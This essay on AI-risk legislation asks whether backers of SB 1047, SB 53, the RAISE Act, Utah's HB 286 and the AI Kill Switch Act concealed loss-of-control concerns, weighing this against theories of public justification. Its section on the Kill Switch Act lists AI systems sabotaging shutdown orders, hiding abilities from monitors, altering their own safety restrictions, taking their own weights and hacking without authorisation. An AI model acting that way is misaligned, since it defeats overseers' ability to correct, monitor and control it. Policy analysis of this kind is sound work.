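The two writers were not speaking for each other, though their statements look like one message for outsiders and another for insiders. The blog's author also counts bioterrorism with AI among the "smaller" existential risks, so he can say without contradicting himself that a bill is about both bioweapons and existential risk.

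### The opponents who weren't fooled

On August 15 eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Governor Newsom about the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". They saw, or thought they saw, a concern with existential risk in the bill, which is further evidence that this concern was not disguised.

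Their wording also suggests that warning about misuse, such as bioweapons, protected the bill less than its critics assumed. The eight members dismissed the misuse scenarios as extreme in the same sentence in which they called the existential risks hypothetical.

Industry groups were obviously not misled into thinking that SB 1047 was about misuse either. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* said that California was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said that the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse".

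But all of these opponents were professionals, and some had committee staff to read the bill for them. An ordinary voter who heard only from Wiener and Gandhi would have had little reason to think about AI escaping control. The members of Congress may also have got the idea of existential risk from the reputation of the bill's supporters, since the word "existential" does not appear in the bill's findings or definitions.

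Voters heard misleading claims from the other side as well. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had wrongly told people that developers would have to prove their models could never cause a catastrophe, that honest mistakes could send them to jail, and that the rules applied directly to startups. Brookings' summary of the bill's aims gives weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as examples and leaves out models that act on their own. Brookings was a sympathetic outsider, so Wiener's emphasis can't have been very unusual.

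Newsom's main objection to the bill, in the passage of *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that Astral Codex Ten quotes, was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Suspicion that its backers had hidden something was not his reason for the veto, and in the message he even credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

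### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The charge is much harder to make against Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. In the opening findings of the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature warns of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and lists loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

The phrase appears again among the incidents that companies must report: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." The definition of catastrophic risk covers the same danger in its clause on models that evade control.

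New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, including the clause that names the danger. Legislators in both states could see that the bills covered more than misuse.

The public case for SB 53 also went beyond misuse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* listed evasion of control among the risks the bill addressed. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that supporters included a large union, a state oversight body and "several groups concerned that AI can go rogue and harm people." A supporter who talked only about bioweapons would still have been choosing what to emphasize, but no one could plausibly claim that the disputed reason, loss of control, was a secret.

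Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which described loss of control without using the term, and later signed SB 53, which names it. This doesn't show that being explicit helped, because SB 53 also requires much less of companies, but naming the danger evidently didn't stop the bill from becoming law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill is more explicit still. The US House of Representatives text would allow the government to order a shutdown only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

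- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", for example a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

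None of these is mainly about human criminals. A terrorist attack aided by an AI model might count, since the developer would not have intended it, but the drafters clearly meant something else.

The sponsors' public case for the bill matches its text on loss of control. Two weeks after introducing the bill, Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass it this year because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

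If anything, the sponsors overstated what the bill would do about misuse. Ted Lieu's office said the bill would address the problem of two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had shut down because of their hacking abilities. But a model that is merely good at hacking has not caused a covered incident. The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users who broke the law, and they might do so voluntarily. The government's emergency power would be hard to use against an ability nobody had yet misused.

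A critic can't accuse Lieu and Moran of hiding their concern about rogue AI, so the charge can only be made against the bill's supporters. Lieu's office lists several advocacy groups as supporters, including ControlAI, the AI Policy Network and Americans for Responsible Innovation. If groups like these rely on the same few donors, their endorsements are less independent than they appear. That would matter to anyone judging how much support the bill has, but it would not make the bill's stated purpose less honest.

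### What The Dossier claims about HB 286

Funding is at the centre of the most detailed attack on HB 286. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a fiercely hostile article from 2026, describes what it calls a playbook. Activists find Republican legislators who are sceptical of AI, present regulation as protection for children, commission a poll, hire well-connected local Republicans and move quickly "before the funding sources become the story." The article makes several claims about money and personnel in Utah:

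- Encode AI gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign on January 14, five days before he introduced the bill.
- Encode gets funding from the Future of Life Institute, which the article places in a donor network around Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.
- Nick Beckstead, who runs the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's main vehicle for giving, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving.
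- The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for the bill.

The claims about the donation and the grants come from The Dossier, and campaign finance reports and tax filings could confirm or refute them.

Even if the donation is real, it proves little about why Fiefia sponsored HB 286. A thirteen-page bill takes longer than five days to prepare, advocacy groups often give money to politicians who already agree with them, and Fiefia had worked on child safety before. Voters might reasonably want to know that a group lobbying for his bill had also donated to his campaign, but the donation can't show whether he cared more about children or about rogue AI.

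Beckstead's career is better evidence, though it concerns the Secure AI Project and not Fiefia. Someone who spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism, may well share that movement's worry about AI destroying humanity. But the Secure AI Project had already described its aim publicly, though vaguely, and The Dossier's information only makes that description easier to interpret.

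The article is right that HB 286 went well beyond protecting children, and its claim that the bill closely followed SB 53 matches Model Republic's sympathetic analysis. It is wrong to call child safety "mere window dressing", because the bill did require child protection plans. The article also says that the bill failed only because of the White House, but the House had set it aside a week before the White House sent its memo.

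Joseph Gordon-Levitt told the Utah committee that children suffer most from AI. The Dossier says that he spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2017, and Astral Codex Ten, which was on his side, had called him a long-time effective altruist in 2024. He may have meant what he said about children, since people can worry about both halves of the bill. Still, some committee members might have weighed a celebrity's testimony differently if they had known about his interest in the other half.

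This supports at most a charge of omission against Fiefia. The Dossier has no evidence that anyone lied about the bill, but its account strengthens the suspicion that some of his allies cared most about the part he didn't discuss.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The Dossier also suggests that HB 286 served Anthropic's "competitive and regulatory interests". Economists call the pattern behind this sort of suspicion "bootleggers and Baptists". Bruce Yandle, an American economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described it in 1983 using laws that ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support such a law because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, while the bootleggers, who can't make their case in public, can quietly help with money. The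 two groups don't have to cooperate.

In a debate about frontier AI, the obvious candidate for the bootlegger is a company that gains when the law burdens its rivals. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently. A company that already does this work stands to gain from a law that makes its competitors do it too, so the Dossier's suspicion of Anthropic is not absurd.

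The history of SB 1047 somewhat weakens the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so it is hard to see as a plot by the big AI companies to protect themselves. It could still have suited Anthropic alone, but Anthropic came round to it only after getting changes, including one that a company seeking heavy rules for its rivals would not have asked for. According to Brookings, that change significantly weakened the bill by preventing the attorney general from suing before harm had happened or was imminent.

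Yandle's model also fits the accusation about hidden motives only loosely. An advocate who fears loss of control but talks about bioweapons doesn't stand to profit from the law as a bootlegger does. She is more like one of the Baptists, because she supports the law out of conviction, but her own reason for supporting it is less popular than the one she gives.

Some of SB 1047's supporters were closer to Yandle's bootleggers, and were quite open about it. Astral Codex Ten describes a letter in which the actors' union SAG-AFTRA seemed to object mainly to AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill would have done nothing to stop. Ball noted that some of the actors who backed the bill dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

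Showing that bootleggers profit from a Sunday closing law doesn't refute the Baptists' argument for it. The law may still reduce drunkenness, and a requirement to report accidents may be a good one even if a company gains from it.

### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

The concealed backer in the clearest example is an AI company, not the people who want to restrain it. Futurism, a technology news site, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations across the country to endorse a set of policy proposals. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and OpenAI had funded it, but organisers told the Standard that nobody had mentioned this to them.

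The proposals closely resembled child-safety legislation in California that OpenAI had endorsed. According to Futurism, that legislation would have protected AI companies from liability. At least two organisations withdrew their support after learning who was behind the coalition.

The available evidence suggests that the coalition omitted OpenAI's involvement from its emails rather than lying about it. One organiser, who spoke anonymously, called the emails "pretty misleading" but was reluctant to call them lies. It was also possible to find out about OpenAI's involvement, as Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit FairPlay for Kids, did before declining to join.

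But the omission was more serious than most, because the missing fact changed people's decisions. At least two of the groups that had endorsed OpenAI's proposals left after learning it, whereas it is unclear whether a speech about rogue AI would have changed any votes on the Utah committee.

Futurism's account is second-hand and relies partly on anonymous sources. If it is accurate, OpenAI was the bootlegger in this campaign and recruited the Baptists itself. The company may sincerely want children to be safe, and anyone can judge its proposals on their merits. But lawmakers who hear that parents' groups want a rule will assume that the groups are not speaking for a company that would have to obey it.

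By comparison, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI put their own names on the press release for HB 286, so a legislator could look them up. The Dossier claims that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated a different organisation, Humans First, which then presented itself as a movement of "everyday people" without disclosing its funders. If that is true, the criticism of OpenAI's coalition applies to Humans First too.

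### Existential risk as the cover story

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction hides the real agenda. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues this for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. When scientists found that cigarettes were harmful, he writes, tobacco companies asked for more research, but AI executives do something new and talk up future dangers. On his account, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and suggests that only the people who build AI can control it.

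His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months after that, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

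He doesn't claim to have found a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. But that is a claim about their motives, which a sequence of events can't establish.

Kayser-Bril also describes the extinction statement of May 2023 as the work of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it, and a year later the Center was sponsoring SB 1047 over OpenAI's opposition. Kayser-Bril leaves this out, and it is hard to reconcile with his theory that the statement was meant to ward off regulation.

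Kayser-Bril's theory fits some of the companies better. Lessig pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 while saying that their most powerful models might soon pose the kinds of risk it covered. A company that warns of disaster and then fights a law meant to prevent it is doing roughly what Kayser-Bril describes.

The claim that existential risk draws attention away from present harms doesn't fit California very well. Lofgren made a milder version of it, complaining that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes, discrimination or lost jobs. Wiener replied that the Legislature had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, about 30 of which were still under consideration, and he listed nine on subjects such as deepfakes, discrimination and election advertising. Lessig compared the complaint to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. Their answers concern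 only one state's legislature, though, and not what happened in Brussels or what journalists chose to cover.

The Dossier and Kayser-Bril could easily both be right about different people, but not about the same person, who would have to be using talk of children to hide the issue of extinction and also doing the reverse. Together, their charges also make it difficult for an advocate to avoid suspicion, because whichever danger she mentions first, someone will say it is a distraction from the other.

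### The five bills compared

The table gives each bill's position as of late November 2026.

| Bill | Is loss of control named in the text? | Main public case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Not by name in the findings or definitions, which describe autonomous behaviour and the escape of model weights | Bioweapons and cyberattacks | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
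| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Yes, in the findings and the list of reportable incidents | Transparency about catastrophic risks | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Yes, as a model evading control | Disclosure rules in line with California's | The governor signed it in December 2025; it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| HB 286 (Utah, 2026) | Yes, as a model evading control | Child safety | The House set it aside in February 2026 and never took a final vote |
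| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress, 2026) | Yes, with its own definition | AI systems that go rogue | Still in committee |

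## The argument from democratic accountability

Showing that a sponsor kept quiet about her main reason does not show that anything is wrong with her law. Politicians leave things out all the time, and most of the five bills name loss of control in their own text. To get from a sponsor's silence to a fault in the law itself, a critic needs an argument about what lawmakers owe the public. It could go like this:

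1. Lawmakers must justify coercive laws to the people whom those laws bind.
2. The justification they give must be the one that actually supports the law.
3. Lawmakers who talk about misuse when loss of control is what supports the law withhold that justification.
4. So the law lacks legitimacy, even if it is good policy.

A law is legitimate, in this sense, if the people who made it had the right to impose it, whether or not the law is wise. If a general seized power and set an excellent speed limit, drivers could still question his right to set it.

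Three imaginary state senators, Okafor, Silva and Dunne, help to test the argument. They back a bill that would make frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities, restrict access to model weights and report serious incidents. All three do so because they fear loss of control. Okafor says this in her floor speech. Silva talks only about bioweapons in hers, and nobody asks her about anything else. Dunne's speech is also about bioweapons, but when a reporter asks whether she is worried about AI escaping human control, she says no.

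### Do lawmakers owe everyone a justification?

Many liberal philosophers hold that governments must be able to justify their use of power to all citizens by good reasons, as Fuerstein (2012) describes in *Epistemic Trust and Liberal Justification*. Donahue (2023), in *The Dark Knowledge Problem*, states a stricter version, on which a law is legitimate only if every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason, of the right kind, to accept it. An atheist would have no such reason to accept a law that makes sense only if God exists, and on this view that counts against the law even if God does exist.

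The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they think the belief that AI poses an existential risk is one of these.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on how little reason forecasters can give a sceptic to accept their estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can use past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids from how often small ones hit, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgement and track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections tells us little about extinction,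 and that exaggerating rare dangers hardly hurts a forecaster's track record. They imagine one forecaster who is always exactly right and another who is just as good but never gives any event less than a 1% chance. Under one common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million predictions to tell them apart.

They also cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022, whose participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds. This is good evidence that informed people can reasonably disagree about the risk.

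The essay predates the breach of Hugging Face, but the breach did little to settle the question of extinction, which is about as open now as when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

### Why candour alone doesn't answer this

This principle does not help Okafor. She has been completely honest, but if reasonable people can reject the danger she fears, she is still asking the state to limit their freedom because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction even though they called it "admirably blunt", so their complaint was not about concealment.

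A critic who demands to hear a sponsor's real reason for a law may have no intention of accepting that reason. This isn't dishonest, but the critic then has two separate complaints, one about hiding a concern with existential risk and one about using existential risk as a basis for law at all. A sponsor who admits this concern answers only the first.

How strongly Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to Okafor depends on what she says and what she wants. It applies in full if she warns of extinction. But if she points to the Hugging Face breach and says that a similar one at a hospital network could kill 50 people, she relies on a much less speculative belief, and the state laws set their threshold at about 50 casualties.

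The burden the bill imposes also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against restrictions on AI development, including limits on releasing models openly, which would take something valuable from people who may never accept the reason. They say that satisfying every reasonable person matters less when a policy's stakes are lower. A duty to report incidents is a fairly light burden, and it falls mainly on companies, some of whose leaders signed the statement on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible", which the senators' bill might do if it helped enough against bioweapons.

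More generally, the principle threatens to rule out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) raises the worry that people disagree not only about religion but about almost all political values, including equality of opportunity. People also disagree about predictions. Donahue lists climate change and pandemic response among the subjects on which well-meaning experts disagree. A legislature that waited for every reasonable person to accept the forecast could do very little about either.

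### The risk of doing nothing

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that justifying leaving people exposed to a risk also depends on a contested belief. If the senators' bill fails, the public lives with whatever danger there is. That is acceptable only if the danger is small, which reasonable people can also reject.

A reader made nearly this point in a comment under the essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse? The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if the risk is high.

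Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with those who want the government to restrict freedom. This answer has some merit, because a state threatens people with penalties when it passes a law but not when it does nothing.

An AI developer may be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. If a company wanted to store an unfamiliar chemical in a tank at its factory next to a school, few liberals would insist that the parents convince every reasonable person that the tank would leak before the government acted. Most would want some evidence, and more of it if the parents wanted to close the factory than if they only wanted an alarm on the tank. The asymmetry between restricting a developer and leaving it alone is a good reason to ask for better evidence before passing harsher laws, but it doesn't excuse governments from having to defend inaction.

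Governments can also use law to stop other governments from acting, as the federal FRONTIER Act would do to the states. This too is a use of legal power, so the Act's supporters owe people a justification, whether that is doubt about the risk or a wish for one set of national rules.

### Kant's test and what it catches

Even if lawmakers owe people a justification, it doesn't follow that they must give the reason that actually moved them. A reason can support a law by making the law worth its burdens, no matter who thought of the reason, or in the sense that it moved someone to propose the law. Bioweapons may be a good reason for the senators' bill even though they aren't what moved Silva. Critics need a principle that explains why her motive matters.

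The oldest candidate comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxim, the rule on which someone acts, is "incompatible with publicity." Kant thought that if a plan would fail once announced, that is because everyone would resist it, and they would resist it because it threatens them unjustly. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it.

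The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's test applies to maxims, not motives, so Silva can keep her fears to herself. But she is following a rule, something like "When my colleagues would reject my real reason, I give them a different one." If she announced that rule at the start of her speech, the speech might not persuade them. Dunne's rule includes lying to anyone who asks, so it would be even less likely to work if announced.

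The legal philosopher David Luban examines the test in *The Publicity Principle* (1996), where he contrasts Kant's ideal of citizens who think for themselves with the view, going back to Plato, that governments need noble lies. In one of his hypothetical cases, which is close to Silva's, the courts' real aim is to keep the peace, but people accept rulings more readily if they think the aim is justice. The courts could not announce this policy without undermining it.

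But the result of the test depends on how broadly one states the rule. A judge could announce that officials may pursue one legitimate goal under the name of another when this works better, without defeating any particular plan. Silva could likewise say that legislators may argue for a worthwhile law using whichever good reason persuades people. Many voters probably assume that politicians already do this. If the rule is very specific, though, the test becomes absurdly strict. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, and nobody thinks that makes the raid unjust.

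Luban sensibly suggests repairing the test by asking why publicity would spoil the plan. The need for secrecy is a bad sign if people would resist on morally decent grounds, but it may mean very little if they would resist because they dislike anything complicated.

Whether Silva's silence about loss of control wrongs her colleagues depends on why they would have voted no. They may have thought about loss of control and consider it too unlikely to justify the cost of the bill, in which case her silence bypasses a judgement they were entitled to make. Or the subject may remind them of "The Terminator" and they don't want to be laughed at, in which case it is less clear that she wrongs them. She will often not know which reason applies, and she has an obvious incentive to assume that they are being silly.

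### Rawls and Schwartzman on sincerity

John Rawls, the philosopher behind much of the modern debate, thought that citizens and officials have a duty of civility. They should be able to explain the laws they support with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept. At first, this seems to excuse Silva, who left out a reason that many of her colleagues reject and gave them one they share. A duty to use only shared reasons appears to encourage people to offer arguments they don't believe, which philosophers call the insincerity objection.

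Rawls could have replied in two ways. He eventually allowed people to bring controversial reasons into public debate as long as they also gave adequate shared reasons in due course, so his view did not require Silva to hide her fear. He also thought that officials should sincerely believe that the reasons they offer are sufficient.

That condition is easier to meet than critics might expect. Suppose Silva worries deeply about AI escaping control but also thinks the threat of bioweapons would justify the bill by itself. She can then sincerely defend the bill by citing bioweapons, which she couldn't do if she privately thought that threat was overblown.

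In *The Sincerity of Public Reason*, Micah Schwartzman (2011) defends a principle of sincere public justification, which requires speakers to publicly give a shared reason they believe is good. He rejects both a stricter principle that would also regulate their motives and a looser one that would let them believe in such a reason without stating it. His position is awkward for critics of misuse arguments, because even one of the main defenders of sincerity doesn't require the stated reason to be the one that moves the speaker.

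He defends giving reasons in public mainly because it improves political decisions. This counts against Silva. The bill guards model weights against outsiders but hardly restricts what a model can reach from inside the company. A colleague might have noticed this if Silva had mentioned loss of control, but nobody will point it out in a debate about terrorists.

Others think motives matter more than this. Michael Neblo's *Motive Matters* considers someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. He could use respectable arguments against the policy, but Neblo says we would surely not call him a reasonable participant in public reasoning. The example is persuasive, but largely because the man's motive is vile. The fear that AI will escape control may be mistaken, but it is a fear for other people's safety and does not insult anyone the law binds.

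Donahue describes a case with a less offensive motive. Addison wants to drill a public well at a spot she has chosen with a dowsing rod. She knows Brianna thinks dowsing is nonsense, so she offers a sound scientific argument for the same spot, and Brianna accepts it. Donahue says that, on the usual view of public justification, Addison has failed to justify the well to Brianna, because she can't defend her actual reasons in terms Brianna would accept.

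A critic could compare Silva to Addison, and loss of control to Addison's dowsing rod. But Donahue's own view is more lenient. In another of his cases, a government hydrologist called Cecilia tells Brianna where to drill and doesn't mention that she relied on computer simulations, which Brianna distrusts. Donahue thinks Cecilia can still justify the well to Brianna. In his view, justification depends on whether the speaker has an adequate moral character, not on whether the listener would accept everything behind the advice.

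Silva falls between the two. Like Cecilia, she may have good grounds that her audience unfairly distrusts. But Cecilia and Brianna both want water, whereas Silva's colleagues think they are getting protection from terrorists and she is mainly after something else. Dunne is in a worse position than either, because Cecilia didn't lie about the simulations.

Some philosophers would draw the line there. Brian Carey's "Public Reason: Honesty, Not Sincerity" states that position in its title. A rule requiring honesty but not sincerity would prohibit Dunne's false answer without making Silva volunteer everything she believes.

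### The defence of secrecy

One could also reject the demand for real reasons. On this view, a law needs a justification, and lawmakers' private reasons are their own business. Donahue distinguishes between "public justification" as the state a law is in when all reasonable people have sufficient reason to accept it, and as someone's act of giving them that reason. Silva's insincerity might spoil her act of justification, but it can't remove a good reason that her colleagues have anyway.

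In *Government House Moral Theory*, Brian Kogelmann (2021) considers whether officials may ever hide the reasons and moral theories behind their policies. He tries to build a case for a complete ban from the work of the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who hated such concealment. He concludes that none of the arguments works and that the ban lacks a compelling justification.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010) go further in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defending the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's claim that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They are utilitarians, who judge actions by how much good they do. Singer explained one of their examples in an interview that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted as *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. Perhaps well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare, but if campaigners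 said so, most people would give up on the idea. It might be better to ask for 10% of their income and raise more money.

Silva could borrow this argument. She could say that if she talks about loss of control, the bill will fail and everyone will be less safe, so she asks for what she can get.

Williams objected that such reasoning belongs to "Government House". He had in mind colonial officials who taught simple rules to the people they governed and privately allowed themselves exceptions. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that the colonial attitude was objectionable but deny that secrecy has to involve it, because a person can have good reason to keep something quiet without thinking she belongs to a wiser race or class.

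That is a fair answer to the charge of snobbery. But Silva must still think she knows better than her colleagues about this particular risk, or she would let them judge it. Luban rightly replies to people who trust elites that even if the wise are few, as leaders are, it doesn't follow that the leaders are the wise ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find that even specialists are mostly guessing when they forecast extinction, which is a reason to be especially doubtful of those forecasts. Silva might know much more than her colleagues about how models behave in tests, but she would have trouble showing that she knows much more about whether those models will one day take over.

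De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend secrecy, but they also accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances, as Brad Hooker notes in his reply to them, *Publicity in morality*. Singer said in the interview that if someone thought about the 10% figure and asked why it wasn't higher, he would be prepared to explain. By that standard, Silva may keep quiet until somebody asks her, but Dunne had no excuse.

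When the interviewer asked for a noble lie that had worked, Singer couldn't think of one and thought instead of the invasion of Iraq. He believes that some people around President George W. Bush knew that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but wanted to create a democracy in the Middle East. The example is uncomfortable for Silva whether or not he is right about what they knew, because she is also using weapons of mass destruction to argue for something she wants on other grounds.

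### What the public loses

Supporters who defend a catastrophic AI risk law on misuse grounds often withhold their real justification, but how much this matters depends on what the public needs the justification for. To hold lawmakers to account, people must at least know what they are voting for, be able to judge later whether the law has worked, and have a chance to get rid of it if the reason for it fails. The damage depends on how far the stated justification departs from the real one, which can range from a difference in emphasis, through omission and denial, to disguise.

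Legislators can learn what a bill would do by reading it, so mere emphasis hardly makes their votes less informed, and Silva's silence does so only slightly. They miss an argument they might have wanted to hear, but they still have the facts about the bill. Disguised wording would do much more harm, since even a careful reader could then vote for something by mistake.

Ordinary voters depend more on speeches, so silence hurts them more. Voters who think fear of rogue AI is foolish can't hold that fear against Silva at the next election, while those who share it can't reward her and might vote her out for ignoring the subject. Silva can still tell the truth if a voter asks, but Dunne has already given the wrong answer, so voters who try to find out end up worse informed than those who don't.

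Suppose the bill passes, and five years later the legislature orders a review. If everyone remembers it as a law against bioweapons, the reviewers will ask whether criminals have found it harder to get help from AI models. They may never ask whether companies noticed when their own models copied themselves or evaded monitoring. The reviewers could therefore rate the law highly even if it failed at what the three senators most wanted from it.

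Clear drafting can prevent most of this. SB 53's reporting rules explicitly cover loss of control, so officials will collect the evidence whatever the sponsors said in their speeches. A law like that can still work despite Silva's silence. Dunne's denial does more damage, because reviewers might cite it as proof that the law had nothing to do with loss of control. A disguised clause would be worst, because nobody would know to check it.

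Staying silent about a second reason does the most harm when the stated reason no longer holds. Suppose new screening methods make it almost impossible to buy the materials for a bioweapon. Companies ask the legislature to repeal the law, and voters who believed Silva's speech see no reason to keep it. Okafor can say she always had another reason and defend the law on that basis. Silva has to reveal hers years late or find a new excuse, and Dunne has to contradict herself.

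Suppose that bioweapons remain a threat but researchers find convincing evidence that AI systems will stay under control. If the bioweapons threat is enough to justify the law, the law should stay. But if Silva never thought it was enough, her reason for supporting the law is gone. Her colleagues don't know that, so they have no cause to reconsider the law, and companies keep paying to comply with it even though its sponsor no longer thinks it is worth the money.

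Silva's silence might have one benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster used the phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" to describe how politicians who have to give respectable reasons in public can't easily drop them later without looking like opportunists, and may end up acting on them. If Silva has to defend every clause as a protection against bioweapons, she may drop the clauses that make no sense as one. This doesn't always happen. Utah's HB 286 still required quarterly reports on models used only inside companies, even though its sponsor presented the bill as child protection.

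The evidence for Elster's idea is mixed. The encyclopedia cites Daniel Naurin's finding that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to their own interests more in public than in private. It also reports Simone Chambers's worry that speaking to a large audience rewards shallow reasons. That would help explain why a senator with a complicated fear about AI gives a simple speech about terrorists.

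### Is the law itself illegitimate?

A sponsor's withholding her real reason for a law doesn't necessarily make the law illegitimate. Okafor, Silva and Dunne all voted for the same bill. If a law's legitimacy depended on its sponsors' candour, this one would be both legitimate and illegitimate, since Okafor was candid and Dunne was not.

A critic could answer that someone only has to tell the public the reason. On this view, Okafor's honest speech is enough, even for the other two. Something similar happened with SB 1047, when the Assembly committee's staff spelled out the danger that Wiener's letter later omitted.

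The critic's case would be stronger without Okafor, because nobody would then have mentioned loss of control. But if bioweapons are reason enough for the bill, the legislature has still given the companies an adequate justification, and it is hard to see what more it owes them. The argument is most convincing if bioweapons are not reason enough and both remaining senators know it. The companies then have to obey a law that its public defence doesn't justify, and nobody has had the chance to contest whether loss of control might justify it.

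The argument is also fairly convincing if the bill passed by one vote and the deciding vote came from a colleague who believed Dunne's denial. That colleague consented to the bill on the basis of a falsehood, like someone who buys a house after the seller lied about the roof.

"Illegitimate" is still a strong word for a law that an elected majority had the chance to read before passing. If the law were illegitimate, the companies might be free to ignore it, and few critics of these bills go that far. The colleague has a serious complaint against Dunne and a good reason to ask for another vote, but the companies should report their incidents until the legislature holds one.

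## The defence that a mechanism needs no agreement on motive

Okafor, Silva and Dunne all backed their bill because they feared loss of control. Members of real majorities seldom all share the same motive. One member votes for a bill because of bioweapons and another because of rogue AI, and neither expects to have to persuade the other first. Supporters of catastrophic AI risk laws can therefore argue that, if testing models and guarding their weights are worthwhile, people can agree to do both for different reasons.

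### Agreement on the rule without agreement on the reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that legal systems work well partly because people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on the result of a case and on a fairly modest explanation for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he used endangered species as an example. Some people want to protect them out of a duty to nature, others because they keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine, but all of them can support the same law. People can likewise agree on a 60 mph speed limit, and that Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment.

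Sunstein mainly had judges in mind. They have many cases and little time, and they have to go on working together after they disagree. He thinks they should decide each case using the least abstract reason that will settle it. He also sees this as a way of showing respect, since judges then don't attack each other's deepest commitments unless they need to.

This argument applies only partly to AI laws. A court has to decide the case in front of it, but a legislature can drop a bill, so legislators are under less pressure to settle for a partial agreement. Sunstein himself says that abstract principles properly play a large role in democratic politics.

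The point about respect is weaker here too. A person's religion may be at the centre of her life, but whether AI systems will escape human control is mostly a question of fact, and a senator doesn't insult a colleague by raising the possibility or doubting it. The practical point still holds, because people may agree that companies should report accidents long before they agree on how likely extinction is.

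### Near-term and long-term worries about AI

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who work on AI policy, applied Sunstein's idea to AI in 2021. They saw a "fuzzy split" between people working on problems such as biased algorithms and people worried about much more capable future systems. They feared that if the two groups quarrelled in public, policymakers would dismiss both as interest groups.

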